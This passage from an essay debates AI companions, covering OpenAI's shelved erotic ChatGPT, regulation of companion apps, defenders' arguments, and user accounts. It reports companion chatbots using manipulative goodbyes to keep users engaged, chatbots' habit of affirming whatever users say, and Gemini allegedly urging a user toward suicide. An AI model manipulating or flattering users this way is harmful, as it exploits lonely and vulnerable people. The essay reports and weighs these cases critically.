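In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons. Training on sexual material led the models to produce scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and some investors saw "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

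OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It also said it was concentrating on other products, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained. No launch has been reported since.

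A company that sells AI to businesses has a lot to lose from a scandal over erotica and fairly little to gain from offering it. The incentives are reversed for a small company that sells only AI girlfriends, so OpenAI's retreat is weak evidence of what such companies will do.

### What regulators have done

Regulators have acted against companion apps mostly over privacy, child safety and disclosure. Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and fined it €5 million in 2025 for breaking privacy law. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to provide information about their chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. The order did not cover Luka and made no finding of wrongdoing.

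Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports that legislators in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety within two years, hundreds in all, and that most would require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires such reminders where a user might be misled, and also requires procedures for dealing with suicidal users. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards designed to keep people using the app, but legislators removed that provision.

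Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot won't do much about the practices described here. Butterworth already knew that Lily Rose was a chatbot. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to one, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

De Freitas and colleagues think manipulative goodbyes may already fit the Federal Trade Commission's definition of a "dark pattern", a design that subverts or impairs consumers' autonomy. De Freitas would like regulators to decide which tactics are acceptable when consumers can't detect them. Banning a chatbot from pretending to hold someone by the arm would be easy enough, but a rule against the tactic that worked best, having one more thing to say when a user says goodbye, would be much harder to write.

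## The case for AI companions

Blurred selfies and clinging goodbyes are reasons to regulate the companies that make AI companions, but they don't show that an adult who wants one should go without. Defenders of AI companions are mostly answering people other than Perry. Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK* (2025) responds to a US senator and an Ohio legislator, and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks doesn't mention Perry in his essays on the subject. Both still answer the kind of argument she makes. Someone who shares her premises could reply to them, but such replies would go beyond what she has said herself.

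### Adult choice

Brown is a senior editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*. She first wrote about sex robots in 2015, when the press was alarmed by machines that didn't exist, and she thinks the alarm about chatbots is much the same. Senator Josh Hawley was reportedly drafting a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The Ohio bill would have banned marriage between humans and chatbots, though no government was about to recognise such marriages.

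Brown thinks most adults who talk dirty to a chatbot are enjoying a harmless fantasy, much as callers to phone sex lines did. For some people a chatbot may be as good as a human partner, or better, but she expects them to be a small minority, largely people who can't sustain a relationship or don't want one. If a chatbot makes them less lonely, she thinks "we should just let them be".

She agrees that companies shouldn't design chatbots to be explicit with people under 18. But she argues that a teenager who explores sexual themes with a chatbot is probably safer than one who sends messages to classmates, who may pass them on, or to strangers, who may be predators. Making sexual content for minors a federal crime could also stop chatbots from giving teenagers advice about sexual health, and it would require adults to prove their identity. Someone who dislikes AI girlfriends could accept all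 of these arguments, because they concern the drawbacks of a particular law.

Her prediction that few people will give up human partners is more open to dispute. It rests on the premise that most people want "at least an illusion of mutuality", the sense that the other party returns their desire. As evidence, she says the most successful webcam performers are those who seem most real, not always the most beautiful. But a chatbot can provide that illusion at any hour and for less than a performer charges. If the illusion is enough, her premise suggests that more people will settle for chatbots as the technology improves. Her prediction is safer if customers care that a real woman is on the other end, but then they want more than an illusion.

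The survey data so far support her view. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) cites a British and American survey by Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher, in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

Perry thinks consent can mask harm, so her side can reply that a man may freely choose an AI girlfriend and still be worse off for it. This is true, but it doesn't show that he is worse off, or that anyone else should decide for him. Brown points out that people also use alcohol and work to avoid attachments, and few critics of AI girlfriends would ban overtime for that reason.

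A different reply is that his choice affects other people. Reviewing a book by James Muldoon for The New World, Katherine Cooper argues that men who get used to submissive AI girlfriends may become angrier with real women who don't comply, such as a colleague who challenges their views. This assumes that people carry habits over from chatbots to humans. Some thinkers, making the same assumption, want sexual technology to make its users negotiate consent so that they become better at it with each other. In *My Friend the Chatbot* (Quillette, 2024), Brooks objects that nobody has evidence that people will treat humans as they have to treat their bots. That objection, if sound, also applies to Cooper's argument.

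Some carry-over seems possible. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a chatbot called Noora and developed empathy skills that they then used with people. But Noora's designers built it to teach those skills, and its users were trying to learn them. In BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (2026), Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, makes a more limited claim than Cooper. She thinks an AI partner could reinforce jealous or controlling behaviour in users already prone to it. That seems more likely than a general change in men, though it is also untested.

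### Earlier panics

Brooks's book *Artificial Intimacy* (2021) has a chapter called "Tomorrow's moral panic will be just like yesterday's". Brown also appeals to history. She says that through countless cultural and technological changes, most people have found no substitute for knowing and loving another person. If earlier alarms about intimacy were mostly false, we should discount the current one.

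How much we should discount the alarm about AI companions depends on which earlier alarms were false, and someone with Perry's premises would dispute which ones were. Brooks has another chapter on how ploughs, the contraceptive pill and pornography changed sex. Perry thinks pornography has done serious harm, so in her view the people who worried about it had a point. Defenders can't use its history to reassure her unless they first convince her that pornography hasn't done serious harm.

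Brooks takes some of the alarm about chatbots seriously. In Quillette he writes that social media has spread its users thinly across superficial contacts, often harming their sleep and relationships, and that chatbots could be "the next, far more devastating wave". They might take up time and attention that people would do better to give to family and close friends, a concern close to the critics' argument about substitution.

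The complaint about panic is more convincing when critics use clinical language. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the bonds can be meaningful, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Researchers at Bournemouth University have warned that AI can be addictive, but BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that they were still developing a tool to measure this.

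Critics should probably stop using the word "addiction" until someone can measure it. Twelve inconclusive studies don't rule out addiction, but critics don't need it for their case, since a man can drift away from his friends without being addicted to anything.

### Frustrated young men

Brooks also argues that artificial partners might benefit men who can't find human ones, as well as the people who live near those men. Quillette's *The Unexpected Benefits of Artificial Intimacy* (2023) describes his appearance on the magazine's podcast, in an episode called "AI Girlfriends Are Good For Society".

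He explained the underlying theory in *Involuntarily Celibate* (Quillette, 2022). Over evolutionary history, far more men than women died childless. Young men with poor prospects of finding a partner therefore have much to gain and little to lose by competing for status, and some do so through fighting, crime or war. Boko Haram and ISIS have recruited such men by promising them wives. On this view, incels, who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it, are the latest form of the old problem of young men without partners.

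To test part of the theory, Brooks and two colleagues searched a database of six billion tweets for posts from the mainland United States that used incel vocabulary. The posts came mainly from places with high income inequality, small gaps between men's and women's incomes, and more men than women. All three conditions make it harder for a poor young man to find a partner. Brooks mainly recommended reducing income inequality, but he also mentioned "technological fixes" from his book, including virtual reality, robots and better matchmaking. The book's chapter on the subject is titled "A Fembot army to disarm the InCel insurrection".

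Perry would accept much of the theory. She also explains men's behaviour partly by evolution, and Brooks's point that polygamy leaves poor men without wives supports her preference for monogamy. She and Brooks disagree about the remedy. If men have to become respectable to marry, as Perry argues, an AI girlfriend might calm a man down without making him respectable.

If young men are competing for status and respect, as the theory holds, a chatbot that admires them in private may not calm them, because it doesn't supply what they lack. The study of tweets can't settle this, because it compared places rather than men with and without artificial partners. A reviewer for The Border Mail complained that Brooks treats intimacy as a "quasi-economic problem" and leaves out the psychology. Kucirkova (2021), reviewing the book for a London School of Economics blog, thought he underrated trust, empathy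 and belonging. Their criticism applies better to sex dolls than to chatbots, which people often use for conversation and sympathy.

But the advice to become respectable has a limit too. Suppose a town has 110 men and 100 women, all of whom want to marry someone of the opposite sex. Any one man can improve his chances by becoming a better prospect, but unless some men move away, ten will stay single however much they all improve. AI girlfriends aren't the reason those ten are unmarried. Whether they make those men less angry is still unknown.

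### People with nobody better to talk to

Brooks concedes in Quillette that his Replika chatbot, Hope, has no needs or interests and didn't mind when he ignored her for years, but he argues that human conversation is seldom symmetrical either. Nobody, he says, calls it unreal when a boss talks to an employee or Taylor Swift sings to a stadium.

His examples show that a relationship can be very unequal and still be real, but not that it can be real when only one party cares what happens. An employee can resign and a boss can be hurt, but Hope can't resign or be hurt in any sense that matters. Brooks has a better argument when he says that a chatbot is "better than nothing" for some users, particularly those with "nothing better". He isn't one of those users himself, and he never found himself wanting to talk to Hope, because she validated everything he said and never surprised him.

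Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including the psychologist Paul Bloom, give a more general version of this defence in *In praise of empathic AI*. They propose that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, despite serious pitfalls, partly because AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people. Their proposal doesn't require the AI to feel anything, because it concerns how these expressions make people feel.

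Bloom's view that loneliness is a signal prompting people to repair their relationships also gives critics one of their best arguments. A man who has quarrelled with his brother might ring him after a few miserable weekends, but not if a chatbot has made those weekends pleasant. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that people may stop asking one another for empathy, and stop giving it. Asking another person for sympathy is an imposition and often brings unwelcome advice, while a chatbot is always available and compassionate. The harm would then reach people other than the chatbot's user, such as the brother. The trials so far have been too short to test this prediction.

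Bloom's warning also assumes that the lonely person has a relationship to repair. If a widower can't leave the house and has outlived his friends, his loneliness hurts him without prompting him to do anything useful. Withholding a chatbot to preserve his motivation would be like withholding painkillers from someone whose injury no doctor can treat.

Some critics reject the defence even in this case. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* summarises research led by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that digital companions offer older people only an illusion of social contact and may leave them more isolated. This could happen if relatives or a local council treated the chatbot as a reason to visit less. But they would then be at fault, and the widower might reasonably want both the chatbot and the visits. A well-designed product might even help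 him get those visits. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reminds its users to contact other people. Its maker told Axios that users average 50 interactions a day with it, though that figure doesn't measure their contact with other people.

The Stanford finding about users with small social networks doesn't show that people like the widower would be better off without a chatbot to confide in. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) adds that well-being was lowest among those who confided most, but unhappy people have more to confide, and those without friends have nobody else to confide in.

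### Kuyda's purpose and Replika's customers

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, presents it as a product for people who need support. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, she says that clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, designed the chats that early users could pay extra for. Luka, the company that makes Replika, also promises in the App Store that it will nudge people to call a friend, which fits the same purpose.

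Customers began using Replika for sex almost immediately, though Kuyda had intended it for other purposes, and Luka added features to suit them. Female chatbots could send half-naked selfies months before male ones could. Kuyda told New York Magazine that advertisements with female avatars brought in more subscribers than those with male ones. One female user complained that Replika was "a club for straight horny men".

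Someone who accepts Perry's point about limbic capitalism would expect a business to behave this way once it discovers which impulse is most profitable. Kuyda may have been entirely sincere, but that wouldn't have made much difference. Still, this reply doesn't show that users get nothing from the product. A woman who finds Replika comforting isn't comforted any less because Luka earns more from men who want selfies.

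### Devlin and the women who use AI partners

Women also use AI partners, which complicates the case against AI girlfriends. *The Bots That Women Use in a World of Unsatisfying Men*, published in The Atlantic in January 2026, cites a Wheatley Institute survey in which 31% of young men and 23% of young women had chatted with an AI partner. Women also seem far more likely than men to gather online to discuss their AI partners and to console one another when an update changes those partners.

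In Finkelstein's *Are You Dating a Robot?*, Kate Devlin, professor of AI and society at King's College London, says a respectful AI companion appeals to women because of the "toxic crap" they get from men online, particularly when dating. Devlin is more critical of the companies than of their users. The notes to her November 2026 interview, openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology*, criticise technology executives for calling their platforms "neutral tools" after building particular values into them.

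Perry could agree with Devlin about how men treat women and still think that chatbots excuse men from behaving better. But her theory of marriage partly supports the opposite conclusion. If men behave well because women insist on it, a woman with a pleasant alternative at home can insist on more. AI boyfriends might then put pressure on men to improve, provided that the men don't turn to AI girlfriends instead.

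Devlin has also come to think that controlled experiments miss how people really use technology, according to openDemocracy. If she is right, the short trials could have missed harm, but they could just as easily have missed the help that some heavy users report.

### What users say

Sara Megan Kay discovered Replika in 2021, after years of not getting what she needed from the people in her life, and regards her companion, Jack, as her husband. "We're lonely, not stupid," she told Axios. She says Jack is agreeable but will tell her no. The head of the companion app Nomi.AI, who says he has spoken to more than 10,000 of its users, admits that his hardest problem is still chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever people tell them.

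BBC Science Focus interviewed a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, identified as Vera. She has an autoimmune disorder, her friends and family live abroad, and a former partner was mentally abusive and tried to control her. She loves her husband, but he works a lot. She also has an AI partner called Teddy, a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. She says her choice is between talking to herself, the dogs and the chatbot. She wouldn't replace human connection with AI, because it can't hug her, and she has made human friends on forums for people with AI partners. Her husband may have reason to want some of the time she gives Teddy, but she doesn't describe Teddy as replacing the people in her life.

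These relationships can also cause grief. Vera briefly lost the Teddy she knew after an update. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University found that some users spent days crying and couldn't eat or sleep after an August 2025 update to ChatGPT made their companions seem colder. Their distress, like that of Replika's users in 2023, shows how much the companions meant to them.

Interviews with satisfied users also leave out the worst cases. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, fell in love with Google's Gemini in 2025. The chatbot allegedly told him to kill himself so that they could be together, and he was found dead days later.

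Rob, a software engineer in the western United States, believes his AI girlfriend, Lani, may have saved his life. He was caring for two sick relatives when he began talking to her, and he told BBC Science Focus that his family and other supports were failing him. We can't know what would have happened without Lani. But Rob says nobody had offered to take him to lunch and talk about his troubles, and that he would "absolutely" have gone if a good friend had.
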